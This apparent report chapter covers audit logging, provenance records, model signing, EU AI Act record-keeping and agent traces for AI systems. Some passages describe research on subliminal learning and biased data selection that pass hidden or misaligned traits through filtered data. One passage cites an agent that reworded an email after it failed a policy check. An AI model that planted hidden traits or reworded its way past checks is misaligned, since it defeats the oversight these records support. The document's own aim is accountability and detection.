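| event_id | Unique number of the entry | 48213 |
| timestamp | Date and time | 3 March 2026, 14:05 UTC |
| system | Software that wrote the entry | Release pipeline |
| actor | Person or program that acted | J. Okafor, channels team |
| event_type | Kind of event | ServingConfigChanged |
| model_id | Model concerned | mortgage-assistant-v7 |
| dataset_id | Dataset concerned | None for this event |
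| deployment_id | Running instance concerned | web-retail-02 |
| details | Everything else | Prompt 31 replaced prompt 30 |
| prev_hash, curr_hash | Fingerprints that link the entry to the one before it | Two long strings of characters |
| sig | Optional digital signature | Signature of the channels team |

The two hashes form a chain that exposes later edits. Everything specific to an event goes into "details", and an industry can add its own required fields and rules. For example, a rule could require an approval before any record of a completed deployment, so that software could flag a launch that nobody had authorised.

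Ojewale and colleagues built a small open-source library to show that ordinary development tools can write such a trail with few changes to existing code. They describe the extra work as modest but report no measurements. They leave to future studies whether auditors would use the trail well and whether companies would behave differently because of it.

### A complaint about a mortgage

One of their scenarios concerns an imaginary bank whose assistant, BankGPT, answers customers' mortgage questions, estimates what they can afford and directs them to staff. Human loan officers still make the lending decisions. The bank bought access to another company's model and fine-tuned it on old customer-service transcripts and its own mortgage policies, after a risk committee approved both the model and the data. Engineers then released it to some of the bank's web and mobile users.

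Months later, a customer follows the assistant's guidance and learns from the bank's underwriters that the recommended mortgage doesn't suit her income and risk profile. A loan officer passes on her complaint, and the bank opens a review.

| The reviewers' question | Where they find the answer |
|---|---|
| Which version was running at the time? | Deployment events before the conversation |
| What data shaped it, and how did it score before release? | Fine-tuning and evaluation events |
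| Which customers could use it then? | Rollout events |
| Which instructions and settings were active? | Configuration events |
| Who allowed the launch, and with what exceptions? | Approvals and risk waivers |

In many companies, these facts are scattered across experiment trackers, configuration files and email threads. Reviewers with the trail might establish them in an afternoon. But the trail doesn't contain the conversation. The library's serving log holds a hash of each request and response and, if the bank wants it, a short preview. The core fields don't identify a customer or a session, so the bank would need to add an identifier to match her complaint to the right exchange.

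Even the full conversation would leave some questions open. The customer may have left out a debt, or the assistant may have ignored one she mentioned. A loan officer given the same facts might have recommended the same mortgage. The approval shows that the committee agreed to the fine-tuning data, but someone still has to judge whether it should have. Ojewale and colleagues accept that a trail shows the order of events but not their causes, and that the bank will have to interview its staff. The order of events can also mislead, as it did after Anthropic's routine change of 29 August 2025.

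### Recording what came from what

A list of events sorted by time is awkward for tracing ancestry. The core schema has a single field for the model, so if a model were merged from two others, the engineer would have to list its parents under "details", in whatever form they preferred. In 2013, the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets technical standards for the web, published PROV, a common form for such links.

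PROV describes the past in terms of entities, activities and agents. An entity is an item such as a dataset, a model or a message. An activity happens over a period of time and uses or produces entities. An agent bears some form of responsibility for an activity or an entity, and may be a person, an organisation or a piece of software. Named relations connect these and point from a result back to its origins.

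Here is part of the boiler case in this form:

```
repair visit    --wasGeneratedBy-->    approval
approval        --used-->              ranking
approval        --wasAssociatedWith--> clerk
clerk           --actedOnBehalfOf-->   housing association
ranking         --wasGeneratedBy-->    ranking run
ranking run     --used-->              tenant's message
ranking run     --used-->              model
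model           --wasGeneratedBy-->    training
training        --used-->              old repair tickets
training        --wasAssociatedWith--> provider
```

An investigator can start at the repair visit and follow the arrows to the clerk, the model, the provider and finally the old tickets. A program can do the same for thousands of visits, or search in the other direction and list every ranking that depended on those tickets.

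The graph omits two causes that mattered. The longer wait for routine repairs is easy to add as an entity that a manager's decision produced and the approval used. The closure of the phone line is harder to add because no message or file passed from it to the visit. It may have mattered because a call never took place. A provenance graph records the inputs a process had, so an investigator looking for a missing safeguard has to search outside it.

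The two designs work well together. If each event in the time-ordered trail lists its inputs and outputs by identifier, software can build the PROV graph from the trail, so nobody has to maintain a second record.

### The legal minimum in Europe

The EU AI Act requires logs for systems it classes as high-risk, including many used in employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement. These duties don't apply yet. The National Law Review reports that an amending regulation, the AI Omnibus, entered into force on 27 July 2026 and moved the starting date for stand-alone high-risk systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas, gives a starting date of 2 August 2028 for AI inside products that EU safety law already covers.

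| Article | Who has the duty | What the law requires | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | Provider, in designing the system | The system can record events automatically | The system's lifetime |
| 18 | Provider | Keep technical and quality-management documents, outside assessors' approvals and decisions, and the EU declaration of conformity available to authorities | Until 10 years after the system goes on the market or into service |
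| 19 | Provider | Keep the automatic logs under its control | At least six months |
| 26(6) | Deployer | Keep the automatic logs under its control | At least six months |

The list of documents comes from Mishcon de Reya's *Article 18 Documentation Keeping*. Both six-month periods are minimums. The text of Article 19 on artificialintelligenceact.eu, a website that reproduces the Act, and the European Commission's *Article 26* require a period that suits the system's purpose. Other laws, especially data-protection law, can change that period. Financial institutions subject to EU rules on internal governance keep the logs with the documentation that financial-services law already requires of them.

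artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12* lists the purposes the logs must serve: spotting risks and substantial modifications, supporting the provider's monitoring after sale, and helping the deployer monitor the system in use. For most systems it names no fields. The appliedAI Institute's *Record-keeping* confirms that the Act gives no specific guidance on which data to record, and suggests engineering practices that could satisfy it, such as unique identifiers for datasets and training runs.

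The exception is remote biometric identification, which identifies people at a distance, for example by their faces. These systems must log at least the start and end of each use, the database they searched, the input data that led to a match, and the people who verified the result. These records help someone the system wrongly matched, but they are less useful for investigating why it failed to recognise a person, because the systems don't have to log inputs that produced no match.

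The words "under its control" leave another gap. Providers and deployers have no clear duty under these articles to keep logs that a hosting company holds and neither of them controls. Older systems may have no logs at all, because the Act gives many systems already on the market a grace period. The Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026) shows that period ending in August 2030 for high-risk systems intended for public authorities.

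BankGPT is an example of uncertain coverage. A system that assesses a person's creditworthiness is generally high-risk, but it is debatable whether an assistant is high-risk if it only estimates what a customer can afford and loan officers make the decision. The bank would be unwise to let its logging depend on the answer, since a customer's complaint is just as hard to investigate either way.

A written policy may also fail in practice. *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, from the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, says that most mid-sized companies have retention policies but often can't prove that these cover the particular AI systems they use, or that anyone knows how to retrieve the logs. A company can test its policy by asking someone outside the engineering team to find the record of one decision from five months ago.

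### A standard still in draft

Companies that want more detail than the Act gives are waiting for ISO/IEC 24970, an international standard for AI logging. The cover of the draft, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), gives the voting period as 18 November 2025 to 10 February 2026. By June the standard had reached the final-draft stage, according to *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026). Its European counterpart, prEN 18229-1, was at an earlier stage, open for comments from national standards bodies.

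The international standard provides the technical foundation, and the European standard refers to it. Once the European standard is final and officially accepted, companies that follow it should be legally presumed to meet the corresponding requirements of the Act.

VDE's *EU AI Act* (2025), from the German electrical engineering association, summarises an earlier version of the international draft. The system would write log entries during routine operation, when an automated check runs, and when a person intervenes. Entries would include error codes, severity, retries, fallbacks, recovery, times, component identifiers and, where privacy permits, user identifiers. The draft does not require a fixed schema, but an annex includes a sample.

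Much of that list suits failures that are easy to detect. The 2025 routing error and GPT-4o's flattery would have produced few error codes, because the software was working and only the answers were worse. For faults like these, the basic entries are more useful, especially the component identifier.

The European draft, CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), has a section on continually reassessing which events to log. This requirement is sensible because the first investigation into any system is likely to reveal a missing field. Either draft may still change, so a company designing its logs now should use them as checklists and not build anything that depends on their exact wording.

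### Full text, hashes and samples

Keeping the full text makes investigation easiest, but it reduces the privacy of the people who wrote it. A hash takes little space and can confirm that a text someone produces later is the one the system handled. For example, BankGPT's customer could save the assistant's answer as a file, and the bank could compute the file's hash and compare it with the one in the log. If she has only a screenshot, a retyped copy will probably not match, because even a missing space changes the hash. The hash also can't be used to recover the text if neither side kept it.

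Hashing also protects short answers poorly. If a field can hold only "approved" or "refused", anyone with the log can hash both words and see which matches. Incomes rounded to the nearest thousand are nearly as easy to guess. Mixing a secret key into the calculation prevents this, as long as the company guards the key.

Storage is often a smaller obstacle than people expect. Suppose a service handles a million requests a day and records 300 bytes of identifiers and settings and 20,000 bytes of text for each request. The identifiers and settings come to about 110 gigabytes a year, which fits on an ordinary laptop. The text comes to about 7.3 terabytes, which is manageable for a company but contains much that customers would not want anyone to read.

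Sampling reduces both figures and can still reveal a pattern across many users, but it usually can't show an individual what happened to her. If the service keeps the text of 1 per cent of requests, it has 10,000 examples a day. If 0.8 per cent of requests go to the wrong servers, about 80 of those examples would be misrouted, more than the 29 that graders needed in the earlier calculation. But if a customer complains, there is only a 1 per cent chance that the service kept her request.

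Sampling software should pick whole conversations rather than individual requests. If it picks each request independently at 1 per cent, the chance of keeping every turn of a five-turn conversation is 0.01⁵, or one in ten billion.

Companies should log identifiers and settings for every request. They should save the full text of a random sample of conversations, plus any that someone has disputed or where something looks wrong, such as an error, a complaint or a human override. Without the random sample, an investigator would have no normal cases to compare with the problem ones. For decisions that can seriously harm a person, such as refusing a loan, the company should keep the full input and output every time, because each person affected may have a reason to ask about it.

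### How long a log stays useful

To compare a system before and after a change, an investigator needs records from before the change. A log therefore has to outlast the delay until somebody investigates, plus the earlier period that serves as the comparison:

retention ≥ delay before investigation + comparison period

Anthropic's routing error began 24 days before complaints jumped. To include two weeks of normal behaviour for comparison, the logs would have had to go back at least 38 days. The 20-day default that one user described for Claude Code's local files would already have deleted the records from the day such a fault began. The Act's six months would have been more than enough, but would be far too short for the data cascades that took up to three years to surface, or for a borrower who learns of a bad recommendation when her fixed rate ends.

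A company can keep different records for different lengths of time, which is better than keeping everybody's conversations for three years. Records of changes, approvals and dataset versions are small and contain little about customers, so the company can keep them while the system runs and for as long afterwards as someone could bring a claim. It might keep request identifiers for two or three years. It can delete the text of routine conversations after a few months. If a complaint arrives before then, someone copies the relevant part and keeps it until the dispute ends. VDE describes a similar principle in the draft standard, which reserves long-term storage for logs that a company needs for legal or regulatory purposes.

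### When a court overrides the deletion date

A retention period is also a promise to users, and a court can override it. In the copyright case that the New York Times and other publishers brought against OpenAI, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered the company on 13 May 2025 to preserve ChatGPT output logs that it would otherwise have deleted. These included temporary chats and chats that users had deleted, which OpenAI normally removed within 30 days.

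The publishers wanted evidence of ChatGPT reproducing their articles and feared some of it would disappear. OpenAI objected on privacy grounds, but District Judge Sidney Stein upheld the preservation order in June. The duty to preserve new logs ended on 26 September 2025, about four and a half months after it began, under an agreement that the court approved in October. OpenAI still had to keep some of the data it had already saved.

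The publishers also wanted to read conversations. In November 2025, Judge Wang ordered OpenAI to hand over 20 million of them with identifying details removed, and Judge Stein upheld the order in January 2026. Removing names helps, but people tell chatbots about their illnesses, employers and marriages, and those details can identify them even without a name.

The publishers had a fair interest in evidence that only OpenAI held, but most of the users whose chats it preserved had no part in the dispute. The preservation order did not cover business customers whose agreements with OpenAI ruled out any storage. This is a strong reason for anyone designing records not to save sensitive text without a clear use for it, because a lawsuit can override a short deletion period.

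### What it costs to record everything

US financial regulators have already tried to record an entire system of many independent companies. In the flash crash of 6 May 2010, the Dow Jones share index fell almost 1,000 points and recovered most of the loss within about half an hour. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission published their joint report 147 days later. No single record of the afternoon existed, so investigators had to collect and merge data from many exchanges and firms.

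In 2012 the SEC adopted Rule 613, which ordered the exchanges and the brokers' self-regulator to build the Consolidated Audit Trail. It records each order in US shares and listed options from origin, through every change, to execution or cancellation. Firms report by 8 a.m. on the next trading day, so regulators no longer have to start by asking each firm for its files. The builders replaced their first contractor in 2019, and the last major part, the customer database, was not fully in use until 2024, fourteen years after the crash.

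The trail takes in several hundred billion records a day. When the SEC approved the plan in 2016, it expected the central database to cost between $36.5 million and $55 million a year to run. By 2023 the annual budget had passed $200 million. Most of the expense falls on brokers, because each one has to prepare and correct its own reports. In 2016 the SEC estimated the cost to the whole industry at about $1.7 billion a year.

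Opponents said the database put ordinary investors under surveillance and imposed unfair costs. In February 2025, the SEC exempted firms from reporting the names, addresses and birth years of many individual customers, though regulators could still link a person's trades through a coded identifier. In July, the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Eleventh Circuit struck down the SEC's 2023 funding arrangement but did not order the database to close. It held that the SEC had not justified letting the exchanges pass all their costs to brokers and had relied on an outdated economic analysis.

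An AI company's own audit trail would be far smaller and would need no central database, but the trouble over customer data is still instructive. The SEC collected names for twelve years' worth of plans, then decided it could do without many of them. A company can start with the coded identifier, store the list linking it to names separately, and open that list only when a particular person's case requires it.

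## Identifying datasets and models and recording their ancestry

An audit trail might show that "mortgage-assistant-v7" answered a customer in March. The entry is useful only if an investigator can find the file that had this name at the time, but a team may have since fixed a small mistake and saved the new file under the same name. A record therefore needs an identifier computed from the file's contents, and a note of what its makers used to produce the file.

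Suppose the provider of the housing association's repair system downloaded an open base model, fine-tuned it on old repair tickets, and compressed the result to run on the association's own computer. The system now has four artifacts behind it: a dataset, a base model, a fine-tuned model and a compressed model. The association has only the compressed model.

### From a hash to a signature

A hash, a short fingerprint computed from a file, can identify a dataset or a model just as it can identify a customer's saved chat. Two people who get the same hash can be confident they have the same file without sending it to each other.

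Two files with different hashes may still contain the same model or dataset. Converting a model to another file format changes its hash even if every weight keeps its value, and shuffling a dataset's rows changes the dataset's hash. Matching hashes don't always show that the data is the same, either. Some image datasets are only lists of web links, so the hash covers the links but not the pictures, which the websites' owners can replace.

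A model is usually a folder containing the weights, configuration files, and a tokenizer, which splits text into tokens. Editing the configuration can change how the model behaves without changing the weights, so developers hash every file and list the hashes in a manifest. Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* describes each entry as the path to a file followed by its hash. If a customer's copy behaves unexpectedly, comparing its hashes with the manifest shows which files, if any, differ from the original.

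But anyone who swaps the model can write a new manifest to match, so the customer needs to know who wrote the manifest. To show that it is theirs, the developer signs it digitally with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, published a standard format for these signatures in June 2025. As Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025) explain in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, one signature covers the whole manifest, which can include datasets as well as model files. The signature is a separate file, so developers don't have to repackage the model.

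The format accepts several kinds of key, which give different assurances. A company can use certificates from its own certificate system. It can also use a self-signed certificate, but this identifies nobody unless the customer already trusts it, because an impostor can make one too. Sigstore, a free signing service, lets developers sign with an existing login instead of guarding a key for years. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* announces version 1.0 of a tool that signs and checks models this way. To check a signature, the user has to enter the identity they expect and the login service that confirms it, because a valid signature from a stranger is no evidence that the model came from the provider.

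Signatures mostly help deployers. OpenSSF points out that the team that trains a foundation model is generally not the team that deploys it, and the deploying team may have downloaded its copy from a third party. In the repair case, the association could use a signature to check that it had the file the provider released. The signature would not give any information about the tickets used in training or show whether the model was trained well.

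The tool has been updated since version 1.0, and its package page is now titled *model-signing 1.1.1*. HiddenLayer, a security company that helped write the specification, says that NVIDIA's NGC catalogue and Google's Kaggle are adopting the standard. That is encouraging, but the claim comes from an interested party and doesn't show how many models are signed.

### Linking each file to its parents

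Here are the four artifacts in the repair system, with invented hashes.

| Artifact | Hash begins | Made from |
|---|---|---|
| Cleaned repair tickets | 4c1e | Export from the association's old ticket system |
| Base model | a90b | Known only from its publisher's documents |
| Fine-tuned model | 71d3 | 4c1e and a90b |
| Compressed model | e85f | 71d3 |

Hash functions give similar files unrelated hashes, so nobody can work out from the hashes alone that e85f descends from 71d3. If the provider lost the third column, it could still verify all four files, but their hashes wouldn't show how the files were related. An engineer might compare two models' weights and notice that they are similar. But she would first have to guess which parent to compare, and she couldn't tell from the similarity which tickets the provider had used.

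To preserve the links, whoever performs a step can sign an attestation about it. An open framework called in-toto provides a format. Each statement gives the hash of the artifact it describes, and can list the hashes of everything that went into making it. A checker can then confirm that the file that came out of one step is the same file that went into the next. Simplified, the statement for the last step might look like this:

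```
artifact    compressed model, e85f...
step        reduce weights from 16 bits to 4
inputs      fine-tuned model, 71d3...
            compression tool, version 2.3
run by      provider's release server
finished    9 February 2026, 16:40 UTC
signature   provider's release server
```

A merged model fits the same form, with two or more models under "inputs".

Anyone can write such a statement, so customers need to know how far to trust it. Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts (SLSA) defines standard fields for describing how a file was built and grades how hard the description is to fake. At the first build level, the developer only has to supply the description. At the second, a hosted build service generates and signs it. At the third, the service has protections that stop even the people running the build from forging it. An in-house engineer tracing a fault may need only the first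 level, while a customer who has never met the developer has good reason to want the third.

In *OMS model signature and other attestations*, a developer posting as ralphbean explains how these records fit together. The model signature helps verify that the files are authentic, the SLSA statement describes how they were built, and a bill of materials lists what they contain. All three can use in-toto's format, so one program could read them all.

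These tools record only the steps that pass through them. If an engineer compresses the model on her laptop and uploads it by hand, no statement will exist unless she writes one. The provider also can't attest to how another organisation trained the base model. It can record the hash a90b and keep a copy of the publisher's documents, so the record of the base model's ancestry is only as reliable as the publisher's records.

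### Bills of materials

Suppose researchers find a serious flaw in the base model. The association bought a repair system and has never heard of the model inside it. A bill of materials would list the model as one of the system's components, so a security team could search for it in everything the association runs.

Software companies already use two main formats for these lists, and both now cover AI. CycloneDX added machine-learning models in version 1.5, in 2023. It has a "pedigree" section for an item's ancestors and another section for model card information. SPDX 3.0, from 2024, has separate profiles for AI models and datasets, and can record which dataset a model was trained on. In either format, the bill of materials for the compressed model could trace its ancestry to the repair tickets.

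In practice, the lists are often nearly empty. In *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness in Hugging Face*, Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026) studied the 97,940 models with more than 100 downloads on Hugging Face, the largest public site for sharing models. They used an automatic tool to build a CycloneDX bill for each model from its public page.

| Information in the bill | Share of models |
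|---|---|
| Name and version | 100% |
| Licence | 73.1% |
| Datasets | 39.4% |
| Technical limitations | 16.7% |
| Safety-risk assessment | 9.8% |
| Description with real content | 0.2% |

Nearly every bill had its description field filled in, but only 211 descriptions were more than placeholders. A buyer who checked only that the field was filled in would have passed almost all the bills.

Some of the gaps may come from the tool. It found no statement of intended use for any of the 97,940 models, although model cards are meant to include one. Publishers may have written such statements in ordinary prose that the tool missed. The study therefore measures what a program could extract, which is what matters for an automated search but may understate what publishers documented.

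A bill compiled afterwards from a web page also repeats any errors on the page. Erfan and colleagues mention AIBoMGen, a system that writes and signs the bill during training, when it has direct access to the datasets and settings. That is the better time, because nobody has to remember six months later which export of the tickets they used.

### Datasheets and model cards

Datasheets and model cards are older kinds of documentation, written for people to read. In 2018, Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed datasheets for datasets, which explain what a dataset contains, how its makers collected it and what they intended it for. The same year, Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed model cards, which cover a model's intended uses, performance and limitations. Model cards later became the convention on Hugging Face.

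Both formats describe an artifact as its makers understood it when they wrote the page. Neither requires a hash, so a reader may be unable to tell whether a card describes her own copy. A card also doesn't show who approved a release or what other people later made from the model. In the repair case, the provider warned on its card that nobody had tested the model on gas faults. That warning became far more important when the association later closed its phone line, but the card would not have changed.

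Reuse causes a similar problem for datasheets. Werder, Ramesh and Zhang, in *Establishing Data Provenance for Responsible Artificial Intelligence Systems*, give the example of medical images that are good enough for detecting strokes but too poor for finding new signs of disease. An accurate datasheet written for stroke detection could still mislead a team that reuses the images to look for new signs. Werder and colleagues add that reuse makes it hard to identify who is accountable for a wrong recommendation. The team reusing the images can reduce that difficulty by recording its decision to reuse them and why it thought them suitable.

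Hugging Face keeps old versions of a card alongside old versions of the files, so a reader can often recover the card's text from a given date. However, someone who copies only the weights doesn't get that history. The cards also vary in quality. *Learning From the Best* (2026) cites a study that graded them from 0 to 5 and found better documentation among the 1,000 most-downloaded models than among the 1,000 least-downloaded. An investigator tracing an obscure component can therefore expect poorer documentation.

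### How licences and lineage get lost

Licences make it easy to measure how much information survives when an artifact changes hands, because software can search for their standard names and texts. The Data Provenance Initiative, a group of machine-learning and legal experts, traced more than 1,800 text datasets in an audit first released in 2023. On popular hosting sites, the audit found licences missing in more than 70 per cent of cases and error rates above 50 per cent. Some pages presented a dataset as more freely usable than its creators had intended. This can happen innocently, for instance when a volunteer uploads a copy and picks a licence from a menu without checking the source.

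Later studies traced licences from datasets to models and applications. Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2025), in *From Hugging Face to GitHub*, collected details of 364,917 datasets and about 1.6 million models. They linked the popular models to 136,375 code repositories on GitHub, where developers share software. Only 20.7 per cent of models trained on datasets with a non-commercial licence kept a licence of that kind. For share-alike licences, which require derived works to use the same terms, the figure was 3.9 per cent. In 35.5 per cent of the links from a model to an application, the application replaced restrictive terms with permissive ones.

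Jewitt and colleagues call these cases violations, which is probably too strong a word for some of them. Courts have not settled whether a dataset's licence binds a model trained on it. A developer may also release her own code on generous terms, as long as she leaves the model's terms in force and passes them on. The figures do show that someone reading only the final label would often not know that a restriction existed further up the chain.

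Even permissive licences require anyone who redistributes the work to include the licence text and the copyright notice. The same group's second audit, *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues, 2026), examined 28,724 chains in which the dataset, the model and the application were all labelled as permissive. The full licence text was missing from 96.5 per cent of the 1,015 datasets in these chains and 95.8 per cent of the 4,077 models. Of the models trained on fully documented datasets, only 27.6 per cent kept the dataset's notice. Of the applications that used fully documented models, only 5.8 per cent kept the model's notice.

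The applications were much better documented, and 74.2 per cent had both a licence text and a copyright notice of their own. Software developers have had decades to get used to including a licence file in every project, while a publisher on Hugging Face can fill in a licence label and reasonably think that is enough. Habits and page design seem to explain the difference without supposing that anyone wanted to hide where the data came from.

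Ancestry is harder to measure. In *Visible but Not Yet Curatable*, Lu, Qian and Jin (2026) searched Hugging Face in May 2026 for small and derived models and found 191,375 repositories. Only 53.5 per cent had a parent model listed in the field provided. Some of the rest were original base models, which have no parent to list. The figure applies to the repositories this search found, not to Hugging Face as a whole.

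In their check of research papers, one expert reviewed 200 records of papers about such models. In 79 per cent of the records, the evidence was good enough to group the model with a family, such as Llama or Qwen, but only 28 per cent clearly identified one main family as the source. A paper may mention Llama because it was the parent model, because it generated the training data, or because the researchers merely compared their model with it. An investigator needs to know which, since a model can inherit flaws from its parent but not from a model it was only compared with.

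Lu and colleagues propose a short record of seven fields, including the type of relation to the parent and the strength of the evidence for it. They filled it in for a small model, MobileLLM-R1-360M, using only public pages. Its Hugging Face page lists the exact checkpoint its makers fine-tuned, and the code, data sources and licence are available. Publishers can therefore create good lineage records with the tools they already have. Companies sometimes withhold this information deliberately, but a publisher can also lose it by leaving one field blank.

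### Why reading the data is not enough

If a dataset's ancestry is missing, reading the data would reveal many problems, such as duplicated tickets or private addresses. But an investigator could still miss a trait that the data carries from the model that generated it, as Alex Cloud, Minh Le and colleagues found in *Subliminal Learning* (2025).

Researchers instructed one model, the teacher, to love owls and asked it to continue lists of random-looking numbers. They discarded every answer that contained anything except numbers in the requested format, then fine-tuned a fresh copy of the same base model, the student, on the remaining lists. The student never saw the instruction about owls, yet after this training it named the owl as its favourite animal more than 60 per cent of the time, up from about 12 per cent before. They also found that misaligned behaviour, meaning harmful or hostile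 answers, could pass through filtered numbers in the same way.

The effect was strong when the teacher and student started from the same base model, and Cloud and colleagues did not find it reliably when they started from different ones. Their mathematical argument helps explain why. In a simplified form, let Δ_T be the small change in weights that turned the base model into the teacher. The student starts from the same base and takes one small training step, Δ_S, to bring its outputs closer to the teacher's. If training minimises the squared difference between the outputs, then approximately:

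Δ_S · Δ_T = η‖JΔ_T‖² ≥ 0

Here η is the size of the step, and J describes how the outputs on the training examples respond to each weight. The left side measures how far the two changes point in the same direction. The right side is a square, so it can't be negative. The student therefore moves towards the teacher or, at worst, gets no closer, whatever the examples are about. This reasoning applies only if the two models start from the same weights, and it covers only one small step. Moving towards the teacher's weights also doesn't guarantee that the student will pick up any particular taste.

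#### How robust the effect is

Researchers have since argued about when the effect occurs. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) attributed it to low-rank adaptation (LoRA) in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*. LoRA is a form of fine-tuning that saves compute by training a small add-on and leaving the original weights unchanged. They found that the effect was strongest for medium-sized add-ons and disappeared when they trained the whole model.

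Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, dispute this. When they tuned the learning rate separately for each size of add-on, which Nief and colleagues had not done, the smallest add-ons transferred the most. After training on 25,800 number lists from a teacher that favoured cats, a student with the smallest add-on named the cat as its favourite animal 87 per cent of the time, compared with 3 per cent for a fully trained student. Full training could also transfer the preference, but it needed far more data. Developers routinely use small add-ons and large datasets, so the conditions for transfer are fairly common.

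The need for a shared base model is also less strict than it first looked. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) ran thousands of tests on small models from the Pythia and OLMo families in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*. They counted how often a student ended up with a stronger preference than all the comparison students, which were trained on number lists from a model with no added preference.

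| Teacher and student | Students above every comparison student | Median gain among those students |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting weights, training data in a different order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Pythia models of different sizes | 18% | 1.9 points |
| Pythia and OLMo | 14% | 2.5 points |

Transfer between unrelated models therefore occurred in these tests but was usually slight, although one student with different starting weights and data order gained 61 points. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) found no transfer in tests of three animals in both directions between OLMo and Qwen models. The two results are compatible, since a handful of tests could easily miss an effect this weak and irregular. A shared base model is a strong warning sign of possible transfer,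 but using different base models doesn't rule it out.

#### What an inspection could still find

The signal can sometimes be detected. Tang and colleagues generated new lists by drawing each number at random according to the teacher's number frequencies. These lists still produced 40 to 92 per cent of the original transfer in Pythia, but only 5 to 36 per cent in OLMo. So a statistician might notice that some numbers were too common, even though someone reading the lists would see nothing odd. To judge what was too common, she would want lists from the same model without the added preference, so she would need to know which model had written the data.

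*Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) goes further and presents a method for finding and blocking hidden traits without harming the student's performance on its task. It also shows subliminal learning in eight new kinds of task. When the student learned from summaries, it picked up a preference for whales almost every time but never picked up one for giraffes. If the method works in other settings, inspection will become more useful. But detecting a trait in a dataset still wouldn't show who produced the data or which other models had learned from it.

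Testing the finished model can also mislead. In one of Nief and colleagues' experiments, the student model trained with an opening instruction that called it ChatGPT. When tested with the same instruction, it mentioned wolves in 97.9 per cent of its answers about favourite animals. With an instruction that called it Qwen instead, the figure fell to 0.9 per cent. An inspector who used only the second instruction would have missed the preference for wolves. With a record of the exact instructions used in training, she would have known to test the first one too.

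Recording the origin of every sentence in a dataset may not be enough. In "logit-linear selection", which Feng and colleagues also studied, the trainers write no new data. They start with an existing collection of paired answers, one preferred to the other. A model scores each pair by how much a biased instruction, such as one to love owls, strengthens its preference for the preferred answer. The trainers keep the highest-scoring pairs, and a student model trained on them can acquire the bias. The bias lies in the choice of pairs, so it could be present even if every answer had a known author, a valid licence and a matching hash.

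The ancestry of a dataset therefore has to include any model that wrote, filtered or ranked it, along with the instructions that model received. Suppose the repair provider had noticed the shortage of urgent gas faults and asked a model to write 5,000 extra tickets. The dataset would then have a second source, and its record should give that model's hash, the prompt and the rules for discarding bad tickets. The hash a90b would deserve particular attention, because it would mean the provider was about to train the base model on its own output.

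## Recording what a deployed system did

A full ancestry for the housing association's model would show how the provider made it, but not what it did with one tenant's message. For that, investigators need a trace, the step-by-step record of one run of a system. A trace is short when a model reads a request and writes one answer. AI agents produce longer traces because they work through a task in several steps, use tools such as databases and calendars, and may hand part of the task to another agent.

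### One decision by two agents

Suppose the association replaces its ranking system with a repairs agent, which reads each message, checks the association's rules and asks a contractor's booking agent to arrange a visit. On a Monday morning, a tenant writes that half her sockets are dead, including the one for her oxygen machine. The invented trace below shows what happens next.

| Step | Who acted | What the trace records | What passes on |
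|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Tenant | Full message, 09:02 | **Information:** dead sockets, oxygen machine |
| 2 | Repairs agent | Model version 4, prompt 18, temperature 0 | |
| 3 | Repairs agent | Retrieved repair rules, version 12: partial power loss, three working days | |
| 4 | Repairs agent | Looked up the tenant's record: flat 14, medical field empty | |
| 5 | Repairs agent | Handed the booking to the contractor's agent | **Information:** "Partial power loss, flat 14, three working days." **Authority:** book one visit for the association, up to £150, before 17:00 |
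| 6 | Booking agent | Own model version and prompt; searched the calendar: Thursday 10:00 free | |
| 7 | Booking agent | Asked the association for approval | **Information:** date and price |
| 8 | M. Reid, supervisor | Approved at 09:20; screen showed only the date and price | **Authority:** confirm this visit |
| 9 | Booking agent | Booked Thursday 10:00 | |

The tenant's message at step 1 mentions the oxygen machine, but the handover at step 5 leaves it out. The repairs agent wrote a short summary, the booking agent met the deadline it received, and the supervisor approved a reasonable date. The contractor's own log would begin at step 5 and show nothing wrong. An investigator can find the omission only by comparing the tenant's message with the one the booking agent received, so the trace needs to include the full text of each handover.

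The record also needs to include the limits of any authority handed over. If an emergency visit costs £240, the booking agent, with its £150 limit, would have had to ask for more authority to arrange one, even if it had known about the oxygen machine. Nobody exceeded their authority here, but the limit still affects what investigators can fairly expect of the booking agent.

The trace has to keep the result of each lookup because the sources will change. Someone who hears about the tenant on Tuesday may fill in the medical field in her record. An investigator who then checks only the current record would wrongly conclude that the agent had ignored that information. The repair rules can change too, so the trace needs their version number. It also needs a copy of what the supervisor saw, because the approval is hard to interpret without it.

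Failed attempts belong in the trace too. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent whose first email failed a policy check. The agent changed the wording, obtained a person's approval and sent the second version. If the log contains only the sent email, an auditor can't tell whether the agent corrected a mistake or found a way around the rule. A missing entry is also ambiguous, because the step may not have happened or may not have been logged. Recording "no approval required" avoids that doubt and adds only a few bytes.

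### Which agent acted, and for whom

The name "booking agent" does not show which copy acted if the contractor runs hundreds at once. *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, 2024) proposes attaching an ID to each instance of a system, such as one chat session, so that an investigator knows whom to approach after an incident. According to *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025), the ID could also link to safety certificates or a description of the system. But someone could steal an ID, so finding it in a log does not prove which agent acted.

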